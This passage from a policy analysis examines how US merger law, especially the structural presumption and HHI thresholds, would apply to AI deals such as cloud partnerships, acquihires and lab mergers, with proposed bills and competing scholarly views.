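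Merger control has a larger place in the Open Markets and Mozilla report, where von Thun and Hanley ask authorities to stop dominant firms from taking over actual and potential rivals, and to cancel exclusive partnerships that unfairly limit competition. They would also widen the legal tests for what counts as a merger, so that regulators could consider mass hiring, large data transfers and commitments to use a particular cloud. Their merger chapter does not propose shifting the burden of proof.

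Vipra and Korinek do not propose a presumption either. They want regulators to have stronger powers to stop acquisitions, but only those that "can be shown to significantly reduce competition", which leaves the burden of proof on the regulator. They would also consider regulating the most advanced developers as public utilities and, as a last resort, breaking them up. Stucke and Ezrachi suggest more use of structural separation and rules that apply before any harm occurs.

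*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) argues that concentration exists within and across AI's layers. An earlier policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023), warned that such concentration can distort markets, hold back innovation and threaten national security. An opinion article, *It's Time for the Government to Regulate AI. Here's How*, accepts that very large scale may be desirable in some layers. It recommends treating those layers like electricity or telephone networks, with close regulation and limits on owning several layers.

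Members of Congress have come closer to a presumption in bills aimed mainly at large online platforms. None of the merger bills in the table became law. The last row lists a current bill that covers only conduct.

| Bill | Acquisitions covered | Rule | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition and Antitrust Law Enforcement Reform Act (S. 225, 2021) | Those that significantly raise concentration; also purchases of $50 million or more by companies worth over $100 billion | The firms must prove there is no appreciable risk of material harm to competition | 1963-style presumption, plus one based on the buyer's size |
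| Platform Competition and Opportunity Act (H.R. 3826, 2021) | Purchases of $50 million or more by designated platforms | The buyer must prove that the target is not a competitor, even a potential one, and would not strengthen its position | Presumption based on the buyer |
| Trust-Busting for the Twenty-First Century Act (S. 1074, 2021) | Purchases above $1 million by designated "dominant digital firms" | Prohibited | Ban |
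| Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act (S. 2597, 2023) | Purchases by designated platforms that are large enough to report | The buyer must prove that the deal serves the public interest | Presumption based on the buyer, with some bans |
| American Innovation and Choice Online Act (2026) | None | Limits how large platforms treat the businesses that use them | Conduct rules |

Only S. 225 would have written something like the Philadelphia rule into federal law, and it was not specific to AI. It was also tougher on merging firms than *Baker Hughes*, because it would have shifted the burden of persuasion from the government to them.

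H.R. 3826 was stricter still, because it required "clear and convincing" evidence and limited the grounds on which a deal could be allowed. Sykes points out that the bill appeared to prohibit a purchase that strengthened a platform by improving its product, even if the target did not compete with the platform in any way. Proof that a deal would not harm competition defeats the 1963 presumption, but it would not have been enough under the bill, so for many deals the bill would have worked as a ban. Platforms could still have developed the technology themselves or licensed it.

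The 2023 bill, S. 2597, includes the same HHI test as the 2023 Merger Guidelines, but it puts the burden of proof on the buyer whatever the HHI. A high HHI is only one fact that may count against the buyer. An acquisition of a competitor or a "critical trading partner" automatically fails the bill's public-interest test.

Because these bills were written for online platforms, they would have applied to Google or Amazon buying an AI start-up but probably not to Nvidia buying one. Vipra and Korinek caution that rules designed for platforms don't automatically suit foundation models, which are not necessarily marketplaces connecting two groups of users.

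The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would shift the burden of proof, as a merger presumption does, but it concerns platforms' conduct rather than their acquisitions. Senators Amy Klobuchar and Charles Grassley reintroduced it in June 2026, according to *The Unpopular Reintroduction of the American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (Moss, 2026). Reason's *A New Bipartisan Bill Promises Innovation and Choice. It Will Deliver Neither* (2026) reports that the law would cover Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft and restrict practices such as favoring their own products. Project DisCo, a website that opposes the bill, objects that it presumes platforms liable unless they prove otherwise.

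### Efficient scale

If AI is a natural monopoly, blocking mergers could waste money. Vipra and Korinek concede that in principle a single producer would be efficient, because training several large models for the same tasks duplicates the cost. In the earlier example, combining two developers cuts the average cost from $3 to $2.

However, lower costs do not guarantee lower prices. A developer with no rivals could keep the whole saving and charge more than $3, which is why Vipra and Korinek combine their argument about scale with a call for utility-style regulation. In this example, merging also leaves the $1 cost of serving one more customer unchanged. A firm's pricing depends mostly on that cost, so avoiding a second training run gives it little reason to charge less, although it might spend the savings on a better model.

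Another reply goes back to Brennan's preference for growth from within. A developer with a real cost advantage can win customers without buying its competitors, and a merger presumption leaves it free to do so. If the market really is a natural monopoly, the presumption will at most delay the monopoly.

### Start-ups that need buyers

ACT, a trade group whose members include small technology companies, makes the main argument on behalf of start-ups. Its *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026) cites a finding that acquisitions make up more than 90% of venture-backed start-ups' exits, the sales or stock listings through which investors get their money back. If a sale becomes unlikely, investors have less reason to fund the company. ACT wants the government to withdraw the 2023 Merger Guidelines, partly because they presume some mergers unlawful.

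The 90% figure covers sales to every kind of buyer, so it is weak evidence of how a rule for a few giants would affect start-ups. Sykes reports the reply that start-ups would still have enough other buyers, and that some reformers want less investment in technology destined for dominant firms. But the giants can often pay the most, and other buyers could offer less if they no longer had to bid against them. ACT does not estimate how much investment would disappear.

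Much of ACT's evidence concerns delay. ACT cites figures from the law firm Dechert showing that significant US merger investigations lasted 12.3 months on average in 2025, up from 8.1 months between 2011 and 2016. In December 2025 the data company Verisk dropped its purchase of the software firm AccuLynx because the FTC had not finished its review by the deal's deadline. Statutory deadlines, which ACT also wants, would address that problem more directly than removing a presumption. A clear threshold can even help a start-up, because it can tell in advance which buyers are likely to face a challenge.

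The objection is stronger against rules based on the buyer's size. ACT gives the example of AMD, which bought the server company ZT Systems to compete better with Nvidia in complete AI systems. The two firms did different things, so the 1963 presumption would not have been an obstacle. But because AMD was worth more than $100 billion, S. 225 would have required it to prove the purchase harmless.

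The European Commission's review of merger policy proposed a compromise, rebuttable presumptions alongside safe harbors, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). Draft guidelines published in April 2026 would protect some purchases of start-ups but not purchases by companies that the EU has designated as "gatekeepers", an exclusion that ACT complains about.

### Safety and the pressure to compete

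Competition may also make AI more dangerous. Vipra and Korinek explain that developers in a close race may release models sooner and spend less on safety research, and that governments can monitor a few developers more easily than many. On this reasoning, a merger between two leading developers might reduce the danger. Stucke and Ezrachi, who favor more antitrust enforcement, also accept that competition can push companies to release models before dealing with the risks.

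Vipra and Korinek also give reasons to expect the opposite. A dominant developer with high profits can afford larger training runs, so it may reach dangerous capabilities sooner. It also has more money to lobby against safety rules. They don't settle which effect is stronger, and recommend that governments keep the market open while regulating safety directly.

Merging laboratories would have difficulty using the safety argument in court. By claiming that less competition would be safer, they would concede that the merger would reduce competition, which rebuttal evidence is meant to dispute. In the Philadelphia case, the Supreme Court refused to weigh benefits to the city's economy against lost competition, and a judge could treat safety benefits the same way. Congress would probably have to create an exception.

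Laboratories can also cooperate on safety without merging. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, proposes legal protection for competitors that test each other's models, share accident reports or agree to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. This protection would need careful limits, because an agreement to pause is also an agreement between competitors to restrict output.

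## What happens when the test is applied to AI deals

To use the structural presumption against an AI deal, the government has to show that one company acquired stock or assets from another, and that both sell in the same relevant market. A change in HHI is meaningful only if both conditions are met. For many of the large deals between technology companies and AI developers, at least one of them is hard to show.

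### Deals that may not count as acquisitions

Section 7 covers the purchase of "the whole or any part" of another company's stock or assets, even if the buyer does not gain control. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against du Pont over its 23% stake in General Motors, which bought du Pont's paints and fabrics. But the section exempts stock held purely as an investment, and it doesn't apply when a company builds its own models or data centers.

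A cloud company's shareholding in an AI developer therefore falls within the statute's wording. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined three partnerships, partly from confidential documents the agency had ordered the companies to produce. According to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google had invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The cloud companies received significant equity and revenue-sharing rights, and some also gained exclusivity or a right to be consulted. The developers had to spend much of the money on their partner's cloud services.

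FTC staff thought the partnerships might make it harder for other developers to get computing power and for OpenAI and Anthropic to change cloud providers. They stressed that the study was "not a formal legal or economic analysis". Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, told readers to skip the chapter on possible effects or treat it with great skepticism. His caution was reasonable, since the staff had not measured any effect. The study's description of the contracts is more useful, and it does not depend on the staff's forecasts.

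Even when a minority stake is an acquisition, it fits the presumption badly. The HHI formula assumes that two firms become one, but OpenAI went on setting its own prices after Microsoft invested. Under the 2023 guidelines, agencies assess partial ownership separately, considering whether the investor can influence the other firm, has less reason to compete with it, or can see its confidential information. An agency has to prove this from contracts and conduct, without a numerical threshold.

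The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal only if one company gains at least "material influence" over another and the deal meets a size or market-share test. In 2024 it found that Google had not gained such influence over Anthropic, and that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic met neither the size test nor the share test. In March 2025 it dropped its inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI because it found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control.

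License-and-hire deals are harder to classify because no stock changes hands. *Mergers & Cooptive Acquisitions* (Kazimirov 2025) studies three from 2024. *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement* (Snyder 2026) lists a large one from 2025, and American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* adds Nvidia's deal with the chip designer Groq.

| Buyer and start-up | Date | Reported payment | Staff who moved |
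|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | Nearly all |
| Amazon, Adept | June 2024 | $25 million for the license, over $300 million to investors | About two-thirds |
| Google, Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and 30 of about 130 employees |
| Google, Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive and some researchers |
| Nvidia, Groq | December 2025 | About $20 billion | The founder and other senior staff |

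In 2026, mergers worth more than $133.9 million require advance notice. According to Snyder, the four deals by Microsoft, Amazon and Google fall outside the notification rules because they relied on non-exclusive licenses and job offers. The FTC can still investigate them, as Commissioner Mark Meador warned in Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026).

Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, said the agency was beginning to examine whether companies used talent acquisitions to get around merger review (Bloomberg, *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says*, 2026). He also said billion-dollar examples made him "a little nervous". WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) listed new filing rules and a broad industry study among the agency's options. In February, several senators called the deals "de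 facto mergers" in a letter that Torys (2026) quoted. In June, MLex (2026) reported that the FTC was asking the public whether its filing rules adequately covered these deals.

No US court has decided whether such a deal is an acquisition. The license might be enough, since a federal court in New York held in 1960 that a long-term license to distribute another studio's films to television was an acquisition of assets. Hiring the employees is harder to treat as an acquisition, because they are free to leave anyway. Kazimirov suggests treating the engineers as substantially all of the start-up's assets, or asking courts to look past the form of the deal. He accepts that no court should order engineers back to their old employer, so even a successful lawsuit might achieve little.

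The CMA treated the Inflection deal as a merger. Snyder notes that it relied on the license together with the move of nearly all the staff. It cleared the deal in September 2024 because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

The classification matters more for Groq, which designed AI chips in competition with Nvidia. Nvidia's share is so large that an ordinary purchase could have triggered the presumption even though Groq was small.

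### Drawing a market around a model

The antitrust agencies know less about what foundation models are for than the judges in *Philadelphia National Bank* knew about banks. In *Antitrust and AI*, a speech she gave as an FTC commissioner, Holyoak (2025) asked whether foundation models compete with search engines, photo-editing programs, data-analysis software, doctors and lawyers. She said the agencies have little experience with a technology that could both supply almost every firm and compete with it. Kazimirov finds a similar problem with search alone, since a model can replace a search engine for some questions and depend on one for others.

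Whether a merger triggers the presumption can depend on how the market is defined. Suppose two labs have 25% and 10% of a market limited to the most capable models. Their merger would create a firm with 35% and raise the HHI by 500 points, which would trigger the presumption. Now suppose the market also includes smaller models and other software that does the same work, and the same two labs have shares of only 5% and 2%. The merged firm would have 7%, the HHI would rise by 20 points, and the presumption would not apply.

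The hypothetical monopolist test should settle which market is right, but the low cost of answering each query complicates it. If a service sells for $100 and costs $20 to provide, a 5% price increase raises the profit on each sale from $80 to $85. The increase is profitable only if the seller loses less than about 6% of its sales, compared with 11% in the earlier example where the product cost $60. Merging labs would argue that such a small loss is likely, so the market must be wide. The government would reply that a firm able to charge five times its cost probably has customers who don't leave easily. Only evidence of actual switching can settle the dispute, and that evidence goes out of date with each new model.

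Many people also use chatbots for free, and a 5% price rise can't be calculated from a price of zero. The 2023 guidelines allow for a worsening of terms instead, such as tighter usage limits or more advertising, but a 5% worsening is harder to define.

After defining the market, the court has to choose what to count when measuring market shares. *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) gives US chatbot shares for December 2025 of 75% for ChatGPT, 9.4% for Microsoft's Copilot, 7.4% for Perplexity and almost 6% for Google's Gemini. The HHI based on these shares is about 5,800. If Microsoft had bought Perplexity, the HHI would have risen by about 139 points, enough to trigger the presumption.

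But the figures come from StatCounter, which counts the visits that chatbots send to other websites. This method overstates Perplexity's share, because its answers are full of links, and it leaves out most business use. If Perplexity had 1% on a better measure and Copilot still had 9.4%, the same purchase would add only 19 points. Copilot also ran largely on OpenAI's models, so much of its share would go to OpenAI if shares were measured by model instead of by chatbot.

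Revenue is the natural measure of market share for models that businesses pay for, but it misses free use and gives almost no weight to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Usage captures more of that activity, but nobody can easily count what companies run on their own machines, and a short chat is not comparable to a day of programming. Computing capacity resembles the uncommitted coal reserves in *General Dynamics*, since it shows who could take on new customers. It would be most useful for cloud services and is less reliable for labs, because they rent much of their capacity and use some of it for research.

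### Deals without overlapping shares

The presumption does not apply when a cloud company with no models of its own buys a developer. The large partnerships are different because, as the FTC pointed out, all three cloud companies also develop their own AI models. If Microsoft had bought all of OpenAI, the HHI would have risen by 1,410 points, based on Barnett's chatbot figures.

Where there is no overlap, the government can turn to other parts of the 2023 guidelines. One covers deals in which either company would probably have entered the other's market if they had not merged. The FTC made this argument against Meta's purchase of Within, which made a virtual-reality fitness app, claiming that Meta would otherwise have entered Within's market. In 2023 Judge Edward Davila accepted the theory but refused an injunction, because the FTC had not shown that Meta would have entered that market on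 its own.

Another part concerns access to something that competitors need. Suppose a cloud company buys a developer and considers cutting off a rival developer, a customer that brings it $3 billion a year in profit. The rival would lose $5 billion in sales while moving to another cloud. A fifth of those sales would go to the cloud company's own developer, which keeps 40 cents of each dollar as profit. The cloud company would gain $400 million and lose $3 billion, so the threat isn't credible. But if computing power is so scarce that the cloud company can immediately rent the same machines to someone else, it would lose almost nothing and the cutoff would be profitable.

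A court would need evidence on each of these numbers, and the buyer can change them with a contract. In 2023 the FTC failed to stop Microsoft from buying the games company Activision Blizzard, partly because Microsoft had promised competitors ten-year licenses to *Call of Duty*.

Barnett also recounts an older Chicago School objection. If customers will pay $100 for an AI service and everything except the cloud costs $60, a cloud monopolist can already charge $40, and owning the developer would not increase that amount. He accepts an exception for strategies that shut out equally efficient competitors, as Microsoft was accused of doing to the browser maker Netscape in the 1990s. The exception could matter in AI, where a successful developer might later build its own data centers or use its size to bargain with several clouds.

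The guidelines also cover deals that entrench a dominant firm. Snyder cites Google's $32 billion purchase of Wiz as an example. Wiz sold security software to customers of Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Google's, and Google could now offer Amazon's and Microsoft's customers worse terms. Any harm would depend on what Google did later. The Justice Department reviewed and cleared the purchase.

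Snyder, an economist at Yale, looked for cases in which the agencies had used these newer theories. He used merger filings, company announcements, press reports and a commercial database to identify 41 deals by Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft between January 2024 and June 2026. The agencies had not sued to block any of them. He then selected ten deals to cover all five companies and both administrations, and concluded that the guidelines gave the agencies a basis for challenging each one. He also found a series of eight AI-related deals by Alphabet that the guidelines' section on repeated acquisitions might have covered.

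Over the same period the agencies did challenge two large technology mergers by other companies, Hewlett Packard Enterprise with Juniper and Synopsys with Ansys. In both cases the merging companies already competed, and settlements required them to sell businesses. Snyder's explanation is that the newer theories depend on evidence about the future that does not exist when a company announces a deal. He thinks it less likely that the guidelines deterred the worst deals, that missing notifications kept the agencies from acting, or that the change of administration explains the record.

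The count of zero is informative, but it can't prove Snyder's explanation. He chose the ten deals partly because they seemed to fit the theories, and he doesn't claim that the agencies would have won. Some of the deals may have been harmless. The earlier defeats over Within and Activision are better evidence that such cases are hard to win, though those deals involved fitness and games.

### Rebuttal when the lead keeps changing

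Two labs that do have overlapping shares could argue, as the coal companies did in *General Dynamics*, that current shares are a poor guide to future competition. Barnett calls AI market shares "highly fluid" and points to Nokia's Symbian phone software, which fell from 37% of the world market in early 2009 to 4% in early 2014. Marar (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Antitrust Law*, observes that models quickly become obsolete, citing Google's LaMDA, which was replaced by PaLM 2 and then Gemini. All three models belonged to Google, so the example doesn't show that companies lose their position as quickly.

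The evidence up to late 2026 supports the labs only to a limited extent. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), against 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Within about a week, it found that OpenAI's next model was roughly level with Fable 5.2. The lead changes quickly, but the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all of which Holyoak listed as leading competitors in June 2025.

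Suppose three such labs have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market and swap places every year. Whichever year two of them merge, they have at least half the market between them, and the merger adds at least 1,200 points to the HHI. So uncertainty about which lab will lead is no reason to let two of them merge. The rebuttal works better for a lab that is clearly falling behind, because its current share would overstate the competition that a merger removes.

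Open-weight models give the labs a stronger argument. The best are some months behind the leading models. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on one independent index. For work that doesn't need the newest model, a free download limits what any lab can charge. But if the court has counted open-weight models in the market, they have already lowered the labs' market shares. The labs would then need to show that these models could expand quickly, not merely that they exist.

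Companies can also argue that a deal makes them more efficient. Barnett regards partnerships as a division of labor, in which cloud companies supply money and computers while developers supply expertise. Without Microsoft's money, OpenAI might have entered the market much later. OpenAI has also become more independent of Microsoft, which lost its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud services in January 2025 and its right of first refusal that October. OpenAI has also sold business services at lower prices than Microsoft's.

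In Kazimirov's case studies, the start-ups moved the other way. Character.AI stopped developing its own foundation models and switched to open ones, Inflection turned to business software, and Adept limited itself to AI agents. Their former staff went to work on the buyers' models. He ranks Google's deal with Character.AI as the most likely to have harmed competition and Amazon's deal with Adept as the least likely, using circumstantial evidence such as how closely the products competed and how much the investors received.

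The two accounts are mostly compatible because they concern different kinds of deal. Barnett's evidence is strong for the Microsoft partnership, which left a competitor in the market. He applies the same financing argument to Inflection and Character.AI, but it is weaker there because those deals ended the start-ups' work on frontier models. Kazimirov cannot show that the start-ups would have survived as serious competitors, and he acknowledges that they may already have been falling behind.

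If a start-up was about to collapse, the buyer could try the failing-firm defense. This requires proof that the company could not have recovered and had looked in good faith for a buyer that would do less harm to competition. Adept had not released a product to the public, but Microsoft and Meta had reportedly been interested in buying it. The defense would have been harder to make for Windsurf, because its annual revenue had recently passed $100 million and OpenAI had tried to buy it.

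Labs may need the failing-firm defense more often. Holyoak said in 2025 that she knew of no company making a profit from foundation models alone, and she expected pressure to merge once investors tired of the losses. A court would have to decide whether a lab was failing or was only short of money for its next model.
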